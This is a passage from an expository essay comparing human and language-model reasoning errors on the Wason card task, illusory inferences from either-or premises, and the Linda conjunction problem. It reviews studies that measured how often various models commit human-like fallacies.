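Oaksford and Chater argue that people treat the task as an inquiry rather than a problem in logic. Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people feel sick. An investigator can question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. The person who has eaten tripe is clearly worth questioning, unlike the person who hasn't. If the sick person has eaten tripe, the hypothesis gains some support. The person who feels well would refute it if they had eaten tripe, but most people who feel well have not.

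In the model, p is the feature in the first half of the rule and q is the feature in the second half, so A is the p card, K the not-p card, 2 the q card and 7 the not-q card. The investigator considers two hypotheses. Either the rule holds, so that everything with p also has q, or the two features are independent. The investigator's uncertainty is the entropy of the two hypotheses' probabilities, calculated with base-2 logarithms to give a result in bits. It is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally probable and 0 when one of them is certain. Eisape and colleagues used the same measure, with a different logarithm base, for the spread of people's answers. The value of a card is the average amount by which turning it over reduces the investigator's uncertainty.

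Suppose that the hypotheses start at even odds, that 10% of things have p, and that the overall probability of q is 20%. The model assumes that things without p are equally likely to have q under both hypotheses. Call this probability b. If the features are independent, b is also the probability that something with p has q. Averaging over the hypotheses gives

0.2 = 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9b) + 0.5 × b, so b ≈ 0.158

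If the rule holds, the p card certainly has q on its back. If the features are independent, it has q with probability 0.158. The overall chance of finding q is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.158 = 0.579. Finding q raises the probability of the rule to 0.5 / 0.579 = 0.864, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.575 bits. Finding not-q refutes the rule and leaves none. The expected information is

1 − 0.579 × 0.575 ≈ 0.67 bits

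For the q card, the chance of finding p is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.158) = 0.413 if the rule holds and 0.1 if the features are independent. Finding p, which has an overall probability of 0.257, raises the probability of the rule to 0.805 and leaves 0.712 bits. Finding not-p lowers it to 0.395 and leaves 0.968 bits. The expected information is

1 − (0.257 × 0.712 + 0.743 × 0.968) ≈ 0.10 bits

The not-q card can refute the rule, but even if the features are independent, there is only a 10% chance that p is on its back. Averaged over both hypotheses, the chance is 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the probability of the rule rises only from 0.5 to 0.526, so the card provides about 0.05 bits of information on average. The not-p card provides none, because it is equally likely to have q on its back under both hypotheses.

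| Card | Expected information | Share of people choosing it in the 1970 figures |
|---|---|---|
| p (A) | 0.67 bits | at least 90% |
| q (2) | 0.10 bits | at least 53% |
| not-q (7) | 0.05 bits | at least 11% |
| not-p (K) | 0 bits | at most 10% |

(The shares are limits because the four combinations listed earlier account for only 90% of participants.)

The order of the first three cards matches people's choices, and the figures are consistent with the place of the fourth. The result does not depend on the exact assumption about b. If the probability of q is 20% under each hypothesis separately, the values are 0.61, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.01, in the same order.

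The result depends on both features being rare. If P(p) is 0.4 and P(q) is 0.6, the p card is worth 0.31 bits, the not-q card 0.24 and the q card only 0.02, so the best pair is p and not-q, the textbook answer. Oaksford and Chater reply that the features in everyday rules about causes are usually rare, so it makes sense for people to assume rarity by default.

But the assumption is false for Wason's own cards, since half of all digits are even. If every letter and digit is equally likely, turning the 7 provides about 0.10 bits of information on average, and turning the 2 about 0.02. A person who prefers the 2 is then applying a habit that suits everyday questions to a task where it favours the less informative card. People who let believability influence their judgements of syllogisms may be doing much the same.

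The model also treats the four cards as a sample from a larger collection, like the four people in the tripe example. If the rule is only about the cards on the table, the 2 complies with it whatever is on its back, so turning it over is pointless and the textbook answer is right. The correct answer therefore depends on how participants understand the question as much as on the mathematics.

Other critics attacked the theory itself. The psychologist Donald Laming argued that Oaksford and Chater had made unjustified psychological assumptions and that a correct probabilistic analysis agrees with logic. Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that the account was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and did not fit some experimental data. One difficulty is that a person whose confidence in a rule falls from 75% to 25% has learned a lot, but their uncertainty, measured in bits, is unchanged.

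In their reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater defend their assumptions, modify the model to fit the disputed data and propose an equivalent measure of information. This measures how far a person's beliefs move in either direction and, averaged over the possible results, gives each card the same value as before. Their later review, *Optimal data selection* (2003), compares a revised model with its rivals and concludes that some version of it is still the best account of the task.

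Oaksford and Chater themselves say that even a perfect fit would show only that the model is a useful way to organise the data. Whether people are choosing rationally depends on whether the model describes their surroundings correctly. The most defensible conclusion is probably that A and 7 is the right answer to the literal question about four cards, and that A and 2 is often a good answer to the question people more commonly face.

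### Where the standards come from

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He compared reasoning to grammar. Linguists work out a language's grammar from its speakers' judgements about which sentences are acceptable. Speakers make slips, but it would be strange to discover that they are all wrong about their own language. Cohen held that philosophers similarly work out the rules of good reasoning from ordinary people's intuitions. In his view, an experiment can reveal slips, illusions, a lack of mathematical education, or that the experimenter applied the wrong rule, but it cannot show that people's basic competence is faulty, because that competence is the source of the rules.

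The Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's paper in 1981 with 29 commentaries, including ones by Wason and by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists best known for their work on cognitive biases. One obvious difficulty for Cohen is that people's intuitions conflict. Many participants want to turn over the 2, but some of the same people accept the argument for the 7 once they understand it. Cohen needs a way to decide which intuition reflects their competence and which is a slip.

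Nelson Goodman had described such a method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People give up a rule if it leads to conclusions they cannot accept, and give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. The rule and the conclusion are both justified once they agree. A person who abandons the 2 after hearing the logical argument changes the judgement to fit the rule. Oaksford and Chater instead look for a better rule, because the judgement is so common. But the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people could bring their conclusions into agreement with a bad rule. A gambler who believes that a run of red makes black more likely may accept both the principle and every bet that follows from it.

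Gilbert Harman, in *Change in View* (1986), questioned whether logic is the right kind of standard for reasoning. Logic determines which statements follow from which, but not what to believe. If someone believes that all swans are white and that the bird in front of them is a swan, those beliefs imply that the bird is white. But if they can see that it is black, they should give up one of those beliefs. Nor should people fill their minds with every trivial consequence of what they already believe. Similarly, logic determines which combinations of letter and number would break Wason's rule, but not which cards are worth turning over, because that also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The textbook answer depends on the further assumption that the purpose is to find any violation among these four cards.

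In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to use evidence to decide which standard of correctness to apply. They argued that if abler and more careful thinkers tend to give a particular answer, this is some evidence that the answer is right. On the arbitrary version of the card task, students who chose p and not-q had higher average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, than the others. The difference was smaller on versions about duties. On some probability problems, the abler students did not favour the textbook answer, so the method does not always support the answer experimenters consider correct.

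Able students may have learned the official answer, or may be better at guessing what the experimenter wants. They may also share a mistake that appeals to clever people. The method uses ability as evidence that an answer is right, and it works best when the test of ability has little to do with the disputed standard.

In *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued that psychologists should stop judging whether reasoning is correct, because facts about what people do, even able people, cannot establish what they ought to do. They also thought that the search for right and wrong answers had distorted research by leading psychologists to neglect how people reach their conclusions. On this view, researchers could still ask whether models and people choose the same cards for the same reasons. They could test the inheritance and shared-process explanations without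 calling any choice a mistake, because only the convergence explanation requires a standard of correctness.

### Whether capable models could settle the dispute

Stanovich and West's argument from able students might extend to capable language models, though their paper is about people and applying it to models is a further inference. On the descriptive rules that Abe and colleagues used, accuracy by the textbook standard rose with model size in every family tested at more than one size. The three Gemma models scored about 13%, 29% and 39%, and the two gpt-oss models 40% and 70%. If the argument does extend to models, these results would be some evidence for the textbook answer.

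It is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are not independent. Suppose that a reasoner has a 70% chance of endorsing a standard if it is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If ten reasoners endorse it independently, the odds that it is right increase by a factor of

(0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800

If nine of them copied the tenth, the factor is only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which is likely to include many explanations of why A and 7 is correct. Agreement among ten models may therefore add little evidence beyond the judgement of the people who wrote those explanations. Students also learn from shared textbooks, but no student has read nearly as much of what others have written about the puzzle.

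The measure of capability is also less independent of the standard for a correct answer. Developers reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, then judge their ability largely by similar problems. A model that applies textbook logic everywhere would do well on such tests even if textbook logic is not the right guide to choosing evidence.

Disagreement with the textbook answer would be more informative. If the more capable models rejected that answer even though their training text almost always supports it, copying could not easily explain why. A new argument from the models would also be useful, since people could judge it on its merits, as Goodman's method requires.

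Researchers could test this more directly with the card task by telling models that the four cards come from a large pack and how common each feature is in it. When 10% of cards have p and 20% have q, the q card is about twice as informative as the not-q card. When 40% have p and 60% have q, the not-q card is about eleven times as informative as the q card. A model that repeats the textbook solution would choose p and not-q in both cases, while one that seeks information as Oaksford and Chater describe would switch from q to not-q. If the rule covered only the four cards on the table, the information-seeking model would choose not-q whatever the frequencies.

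## False conclusions from either-or premises

Suppose a hand of several cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. When asked what follows, if anything, most people answer that the hand contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because both premises are also true of a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen.

The problem about Jane and Mark has the same form. Someone accepts "(A and B) or C", learns that A is true, and wrongly concludes B. Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, gave 120 people four such problems about cards and asked them to write down what followed. Between 90% and 94% drew the false conclusion, depending on the problem. The conclusion is still wrong if "or" means "one or the other but not both", because the hand with an ace, a king and a jack still fits the premises.

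The participants could handle "or" in other problems. When they learned that there was an ace and a king, or else a queen and a jack, and that there was no ace, only about 13% drew an invalid conclusion. The fallacy also occurs with short sentences. In another experiment, people learned that every boy or every girl was coming to a party, and that John was coming. On problems like this, about 82% agreed with conclusions such as "Bill is coming". This conclusion is invalid because, if every girl is coming, John may be the only boy who is.

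### Premises as questions and answers

The one-process explanation comes from *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* (Koralus and Mascarenhas, 2013), which proposed that people treat premises as questions and answers ("erotetic" means "concerned with questions"). Koralus later extended the theory to categories, probability and decisions in his book *Reason and Inquiry*.

According to the theory, a person who hears the first premise of the card problem keeps two alternatives in mind, {ace, queen} and {king, jack}, and wants to know which is the real one. The person treats the second premise, "there is an ace", as a possible answer, compares it with each alternative, and keeps the one that shares the most statements with it. The first alternative shares one statement and the second shares none, so the person drops the second and is left with the first, which includes a queen.

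The mistake is to drop {king, jack} because the ace does not support it. The ace does not rule it out either. Yet the same steps often give correct results, as in the second row of this table:

| First premise | Alternatives | Second premise | Alternative kept | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace and queen, or king and jack | {ace, queen}, {king, jack} | Ace | {ace, queen} | Queen (invalid) |
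| If ace, then king | {ace, king}, {no ace} | Ace | {ace, king} | King (valid) |
| If ace, then king | {ace, king}, {no ace} | King | {ace, king} | Ace (invalid) |

Almost everyone makes the valid inference in the second row, which logicians call modus ponens. The third row is a well-known fallacy called affirming the consequent. The hand could contain a king and no ace, but the king matches only the first alternative, so the person stops considering the other.

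In *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry*, Hoek (2023) finds this parallel between fallacies convincing but notes that each example needs its own assumptions to fit the pattern. For example, Koralus interprets "if" differently for different inferences, and the definitions grow much more complicated as the theory covers more kinds of reasoning. A successful prediction is weaker evidence for the theory if there were several interpretations to choose from.

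### Asking further questions

A person can avoid the fallacy by asking another question before using the second premise. In the card problem, a useful question is whether the hand with the king and jack also contains an ace. There are then three alternatives:

- {ace, queen}
- {king, jack, ace}
- {king, jack, no ace}

The ace now matches the first two alternatives equally well, so the person keeps both. Only one of them includes a queen, so the person no longer draws the false conclusion. The same procedure doesn't block the valid inference from "if ace, then king", because every alternative with an ace also has a king.

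Koralus says a conclusion is in erotetic equilibrium when a person could still reach it whatever further questions they asked. The theory's central claim is that such conclusions meet the classical standards of validity in logic, consistency with the axioms in probability, and rational choice theory in decisions. For arguments built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that a person who asks about every basic statement before taking in each premise will reach only valid conclusions. Hoek found a small error in the book's version of this theorem but says an extra condition in one definition fixes it.

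Asking every question can produce more alternatives than a person can keep in mind. Four cards can each be present or absent, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and eleven basic statements make 2,048. Koralus and Mascarenhas accept an earlier estimate that people can hold about five to seven alternatives in mind. Seven of the 16 combinations fit the first premise of the card problem, so asking every question already takes a person to that limit. The theorem shows that people could reason correctly by this method, but not that they usually do.

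Other theories also predict that further thought will reduce errors, so such an improvement is not specific evidence for the question-and-answer theory. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Disjunctive illusory inferences and how to eliminate them*, explain the errors by supposing that people picture what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. They reduced the number of false conclusions by asking participants to make additional inferences.

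### When the false conclusion is a good guess

The seven combinations that fit the first premise include two without an ace. The second premise removes those and leaves five:

- ace, queen, king, jack
- ace, queen, king
- ace, queen, jack
- ace, queen
- ace, king, jack

Four of the five contain a queen. If all the combinations were equally likely to begin with, the probability of a queen is 80%. It is even higher if each card is less likely to be in the hand. At a 10% chance for each card, independently of the others, the queen has a probability of

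0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 92%

The answer "there is a queen" is therefore usually true, although it does not follow from the premises. Hoek suggests that many of the fallacies in the book are guesses from inconclusive evidence, and that guessing is often reasonable. A person who wanted to bet on the next card should bet on the queen. But the experimenters asked what followed, and validity is the right standard for that question. The answer would have been acceptable if people had said "there is probably a queen".

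The ace also changes how likely each alternative is. If all combinations of cards are equally likely, the first premise alone gives {ace, queen} and {king, jack} a probability of 57% each (both pairs can be present). Adding the ace changes these to 80% and 40%. People may be responding to this shift in the evidence rather than counting matching words. *Reasoning with alternatives as confirmation* (Mascarenhas, 2021) took up this idea, which connects these logical fallacies with mistakes about probability.

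In an experiment by Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas, the second premise did not have to repeat any part of the first. An invented example has the premises "Either the streets are flooded and the trains are late, or the museum is closed" and "It rained all night." Because rain causes floods, a person may conclude that the trains are late. *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction* (2022) reports that one group's ratings of the causal link between pairs of sentences almost perfectly predicted another group's fallacies. This is a problem for the original rule of counting shared statements. The broader idea that people choose too quickly between alternatives can still hold if causal evidence also counts as an answer.

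### How correct text could teach the fallacy

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica argue that mostly correct text could teach a model the fallacy. An everyday example shows how this might happen. A reader who is told "either Maria took the train and arrived at noon, or she drove and arrived at three" and then "she took the train" may correctly conclude that she arrived at noon. These premises have the same form as the card problem, but the inference is valid once we add the reader's knowledge that Maria would not have made the whole journey by both car and train. Text probably contains many arguments like this, because people usually offer alternatives that exclude each other. A model could learn from these sensible examples to keep the matching alternative, and then do the same with cards, where an ace and a king can be in the same hand.

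However, correct examples also fit a correct rule, which is to drop an alternative only when something rules it out. Examples like Maria's journey therefore do not determine which rule a model learns. If text rarely contains cases where the two rules give different answers, the outcome depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica do not show that the matching rule is easier.

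If they do, the one-process explanation is hard to separate from shared constraints, because people and models would both have learned a rule that works on the examples they usually see. Training small models on artificial text could test this. Every either-or argument in the text would be valid, but the alternatives would always exclude each other in one version and often overlap in another. If only the first version produced the fallacy, the cause would be the range of examples, not human mistakes in the text.

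### Three versions of GPT on 61 problems

In March 2023 Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems, most of them from Koralus's book. The problems covered logic, probability and decisions, and included the four-card task. Some came from published experiments with people, and others tested what the theory predicted people would say. The researchers reworded some problems so that the models were less likely to have seen them.

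Each problem came in two versions. In the first, the model had to produce a conclusion ("what, if anything, follows?"). In the second, it had to judge the conclusion that the theory predicted ("does it follow that ...?"). A wrong answer counted as a fallacy if it matched the prediction.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Judged correctly | 48% | 52% | 72% |
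| Correct both times | 30% | 30% | 59% |
| Produced a fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Endorsed a fallacy | 18% | 23% | 20% |

GPT-4 was correct both times on about twice as many problems as GPT-3, but it also produced almost twice as many fallacies. Both numbers could rise because GPT-3 made many other errors. If no answer counted as both correct and fallacious, about 41% of GPT-3's wrong answers in the first format were fallacies that matched the theory, compared with about 63% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4.

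The increase was much less clear when the models judged a conclusion. GPT-4 endorsed only slightly more fallacies than GPT-3, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 often produced a conclusion that it would not have endorsed. This fits the idea that the error comes from jumping to an answer, since a yes-or-no question draws attention to whether the conclusion follows.

The researchers also tried to block the fallacies by changing the instructions. One prompt told the model to reason step by step, and another told it to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. The question prompt should work better if the theory is right. It did for GPT-3.5, blocking 14 of 17 fallacies, while the step-by-step prompt blocked 4. For GPT-3, each prompt blocked 4 of 8. For GPT-4, the newest model, the question prompt did no better than the step-by-step prompt,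 blocking 7 of 19 fallacies compared with 8.

The comparison between the two prompts is fair, but the totals may exaggerate how well either worked. The researchers retested only problems on which a model had already committed a fallacy, and they do not report results from repeating the original prompt. GPT-3's settings let its answers vary between attempts, so some fallacies might have disappeared without any new instructions.

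OpenAI had not published the details of how the three models differed, so the rise in fallacies could have several causes. GPT-4 may have learned a common-sense procedure better, as the one-process explanation implies. It may also have copied more human mistakes, or learned from raters who found the false conclusions convincing. Comparing three models from one company is not enough to show which of these causes were responsible.

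### A larger test with generated problems

Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, presented a much larger test at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They generated new problems with PyETR, a program that calculates the theory's predictions. The program started with simple patterns such as modus ponens and the either-or fallacy. It changed them at random, for example by adding a statement or a "not", and combined them into longer problems.

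Each problem had to contain between 4 and 11 basic statements, and the theory had to predict a single definite conclusion that was invalid. The researchers produced 400 problems and removed 17 that failed these conditions, which left 383.

They then put the problems into words using 12 settings, including alchemy and newly discovered planets. In one problem, the premise was that either "cosmic dust is transmuting and vital mercury is time-bending" or two other strange things were true. No model could have known the answers from experience or memorised these exact problems. The fallacies also can't depend on causal knowledge of the kind that Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas studied, since nobody knows how the things in these problems affect each other.

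The models had to state what followed from the premises, and the prompt included a warning that possibly nothing did. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated each response into logical notation without access to the premises. One program checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and another, PyETR, checked whether the theory predicted that people would accept it. A wrong answer counted as human-like if the theory predicted it.

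The team tested 38 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models and vote for the better one.

Models with higher ratings tended to have a higher human-like share. The rank correlation was 0.360, where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. If there were no real relationship and the models were independent, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise about 2.7% of the time (p = 0.0265).

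Two other measures of ability gave similar results. For the 19 models with estimates of training computation, the rank correlation was 0.489 (p = 0.0334). For the nine models with average scores on HELM, a collection of standard tests, an exponential curve fitted the data with a correlation of 0.796 (p = 0.0103). These checks matter because Arena votes partly measure what people like, and people may like confident conclusions. But both checks use subsets of the same models, so they are not separate replications.

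### More human-like errors, but not clearly more of them

The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy had almost no correlation with Arena rating. Every problem was one on which the theory predicted a fallacy, so this result does not show that higher-rated models are no better at logic in general. Accuracy is also hard to interpret because any valid consequence of the premises counted as correct, even a restatement of one of them. A model could therefore score well with little reasoning, while more informative conclusions carried a greater risk of error.

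The researchers also found no statistically significant rise in the number of fallacies as the rating increased. A rise would be expected if better models make as many errors as weaker ones and a larger share of those errors are fallacies. An earlier title of the study, given on the website of the Oxford group to which Koralus and Wang-Maścianica belong, was "Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors". Fallacies do make up a larger share of the stronger models' errors, but the study does not establish that these models commit more of them.

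The paper's statistics on premise order make it possible to estimate how many fallacies each model committed. These nine models illustrate the range:

| Model | Arena rating | Estimated fallacies in 383 problems | Fallacies blocked by reversing the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1008 | 6 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 1068 | 26 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 1106 | 104 | 39% |
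| Claude 2.0 | 1132 | 128 | 33% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1186 | 36 | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1292 | 88 | 50% |
| o1-mini | 1304 | 2 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 110 | 37% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1398 | 25 | 68% |

OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo less than three months apart, and their ratings are close, but the later one committed about four times as many fallacies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 have almost the same rating, yet one committed more than four times as many fallacies as the other. Something other than general ability has a large effect, possibly later training or how readily a model gives a definite conclusion. A low number of fallacies is not always a sign of good logic, because a weak model can avoid the fallacy by making a different mistake.

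A correlation of 0.360 is modest. Squared, it is about 0.13, so the models' rank by rating accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in their rank by human-like share. The 38 models come from only 11 developers, and models from the same developer often share data and methods, so the evidence for a trend is probably weaker than the p-value indicates.

Even a real trend could have a less interesting cause than human-like reasoning. Weak models may give confused answers that match no theory. As models improve, more of their wrong answers will be clear statements about things in the premises, and more of those will match the predicted conclusion by chance. Researchers could test for this by comparing the errors with other conclusions that are equally clear and equally wrong. If better models moved towards the predicted conclusion more than towards these, the theory would have much stronger support.

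The comparison with people is also indirect, because Richardson and colleagues compared the models with the theory's predictions and did not give the 383 problems to people. The theory is well supported for short problems about cards, but many of the generated problems are longer and stranger. One example includes the premise that an asteroid or a moon is visible to the naked eye and the uninformative premise that the moon either is or is not visible. The theory predicts that people will conclude that the moon is visible, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but it is an open question whether most people would.

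### Reversing the premises

Premise order does not affect validity, but it should affect what people conclude if they treat premises as questions and answers. Suppose a person first learns that there is an ace, and then that there is either an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack. When the person learns of the ace, there is not yet a question for that premise to answer. The person later adds the ace to both alternatives, which gives {ace, queen} and {ace, king, jack}. Because the second alternative has no queen, the person would not falsely conclude that there must be one.

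Mascarenhas and Koralus gave the card problems in this order to another 120 people. The average rate of false conclusions fell from about 92% to 82%, in the direction the theory predicts, but most people still made the mistake. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people first saw that nothing new followed, then reread the premises in the other order. That may be right, but with this explanation the theory fits a small effect as easily as a large one.

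Koralus and Wang-Maścianica found an example of the same effect in GPT-4, which produced the fallacy when the either-or premise came first but not when it came second. In the larger study, reversing the premises blocked between 20% and 88% of the fallacies, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

The models seem more sensitive to order than people, whose false conclusions fell by only about a ninth, but the two studies measured the change differently. Mascarenhas and Koralus compared all the answers of two groups. Richardson and colleagues started from the problems on which a model had committed a fallacy and counted how many it got right when the order was reversed. Their published statistics match a calculation that leaves out any new fallacies caused by the reversed order. A model whose answers varied from one attempt to the next would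 appear to improve on this test even if order had no effect. Repeating the problems in their original order would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

The theory also can't explain one of the paper's own examples. A small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, committed the fallacy when an either-or premise came before an empty premise of the form "X or not X", but not when the order was reversed. The reversed problem has the same form as the one about the asteroid and the moon, on which the theory predicts a fallacy, so the theory predicts a mistake in both orders. The setting also changed between the two versions, from psychic powers to engineered organisms, which may have affected the answer.

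Order could matter to a language model for reasons unrelated to questions, because at each point in a text the standard network can use only what came before. People also read in order, but they can go back. A better test of the theory would check whether order affects the models' errors on problems where the theory predicts an effect, but not on problems where it predicts none.

### Short answers and longer reasoning

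The researchers asked the models for brief answers and, in the published examples, also told them to answer immediately. Reasoning models had at most 2,400 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) for thinking. A problem with 11 basic statements has up to 2,048 combinations of true and false, too many to list practically within that limit, although a good reasoner can usually find a counterexample without listing them all.

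Because these conditions leave little room for further questions, the one-process explanation predicts that they encourage fallacies. The estimate of only two fallacies for o1-mini, a reasoning model, fits this explanation well. Convergence also predicts few fallacies for a model that has learned to check its conclusions. One model is not enough to show that reasoning was the cause, especially as o1-mini differs from the others in many ways.

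The Arena ratings date from April 2025, and the newest models in the study were released around then. The team excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models then available, because the software could not process more than 20% of its answers. The results are therefore best read as evidence about short answers from models from early 2025 or earlier.

Models commit these fallacies even on problems about invented materials and magical objects, which is evidence that they are not only reciting famous puzzles. This does not show whether they copied a human habit or learned a procedure that usually works, because either would carry over to new problems. The Oxford group has released its problem generator, so researchers can repeat the test on 2026 models with different limits on thinking. The one-process explanation predicts that fallacies will become rarer as models consider more alternatives,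 but not if they merely write more. Giving the same problems to people would show whether they also make the errors that remain.

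## The Linda problem and inconsistent probabilities

The best-known test of probability judgement describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and social justice, and she joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants are then asked which of two statements about her is more probable.

- Linda is a bank teller.
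- Linda is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers, and 80% of those are active feminists, the probability that she is a bank teller is 5% and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%.

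Tversky and Kahneman published the problem in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). About 85% of the undergraduates they tested chose the second statement, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge the statements by how well they fit the description, and "feminist bank teller" sounds more like Linda than "bank teller" does.

The format also matters. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024) cites early research in which 15% of students were right when the two statements were part of a list of eight, and 64% when they appeared alone. These were graduate students who had studied statistics, which may be why they did better than the undergraduates.

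### What "probable" means

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig doubted that most of these people had made a mistake. In everyday speech, "probable" can also mean plausible or well supported by the evidence. People usually assume they are given information for a reason, but the mathematical sense of "probable" makes the description of Linda unnecessary, so participants may have looked for a meaning that made it relevant. Since the other option mentions feminism, they may also have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, which would make the popular answer correct.

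Gigerenzer and Hertwig preferred to ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, and how many are both bank tellers and active feminists. In an experiment by Klaus Fiedler, this kind of wording reduced violations of the rule from 91% to 22%.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tested some of these objections in 1983. When they changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, more than half of participants still made the mistake. They also avoided the word "probable" by asking people to bet on sequences of rolls of a coloured die. Most people bet on a longer sequence that contained a shorter one on the list, although the shorter one appears whenever the longer one does.

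In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that the frequency question helps because it lets people notice that one group contains the other. They had some participants estimate the number of bank tellers and others the number of feminist bank tellers. The estimates were higher for feminist bank tellers, even though the question was about frequencies. Conversational meaning probably explains some of the original 85%, but it can't explain the bets or the separate estimates.

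### A famous problem with a famous answer

Training-data contamination can hide a human-like error on the Linda problem, because a model that recalls the famous puzzle gives the right answer. In the Monty Hall variant with the sheep, recalling a famous puzzle led to a wrong answer instead.

Peruchini and Teixeira wrote a new problem to test for this. Mary is a 22-year-old vegetarian who studies natural sciences and has three dogs. Is she more likely to be a waitress, or a waitress who is active in the environmental cause? In April 2024 they gave both problems to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, 68 times in each format, and introduced each as a probability test. The table shows how often the chatbots ranked the single statement above the conjunction.

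| Problem | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Linda, two statements | 98.5% | 92.6% |
| Mary, two statements | 42.6% | 58.8% |
| Linda, eight statements | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Mary, eight statements | 26.5% | 41.2% |

Both chatbots did much worse on the short Mary problem. They mentioned the conjunction rule or fallacy in 98.5% of their answers to the short Linda problem and in none of their answers about Mary. Some replies named the fallacy but still committed it.

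The poor results on the short Mary problem are not clear evidence of a human-like bias. ChatGPT's score of 42.6% is close to what guessing would produce. Gemini gave inconclusive answers 32.4% of the time, often saying that the two statements were equally probable, so it can have chosen the conjunction in only about 9% of attempts, far below the 85% rate among undergraduates.

A test from autumn 2026 gives stronger evidence that a memorised answer can hide a human-like error. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) examines Jev, a system that chooses between listed options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 attempts, but it was wrong in all 500 attempts at a version with a different occupation and activist group, with average confidence of about 95%. Reversing the order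 of the options did not change any of these choices.

Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 further responses to 30 conjunction tasks, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options. It is a specialised product for fast decisions, so the result is only weak evidence about reasoning models. But the surface-resemblance explanation predicts that the likeness to people will disappear on unfamiliar tests, and Jev showed that likeness on the edited problem.

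A model's memory of the puzzle can also interfere with its answer to an easier question. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description now contains the answer, but the paper includes the response of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, among its examples of answers corrupted by the original puzzle.

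### Changing names and details

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie et al., 2024) tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral on pairs of problems that differed in a few words. The researchers reasoned that such changes should not affect a model that applies the conjunction rule. Random slips could still make a model get only one problem in a pair right, but it should miss each version equally often.

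Suppose that a model solves only the original version of 30 pairs and only the changed version of 70. The researchers divide the difference between these numbers by the square root of their sum:

z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4

Chance alone would rarely produce a value above 2, so this model does better on the changed version. Pairs where it solves both versions or neither do not affect the result.

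In one experiment, the researchers replaced a detail that fitted the description with one that did not. Kai, for example, is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. In the original conjunction, he was a law enforcement worker who participated in cultural preservation organisations. In the altered version, he was a law enforcement worker who was learning to play the ukulele. Nearly all the models did better with the irrelevant details, and also when the researchers replaced a celebrity such as Taylor Swift with an unknown person.

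Jiang and colleagues conclude from results like these that the models rely on superficial patterns. But people also make the mistake because the extra detail fits what they know. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, many people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The experiments with Kai and Taylor Swift show that the models applied the rule inconsistently and made the same kind of mistake people do.

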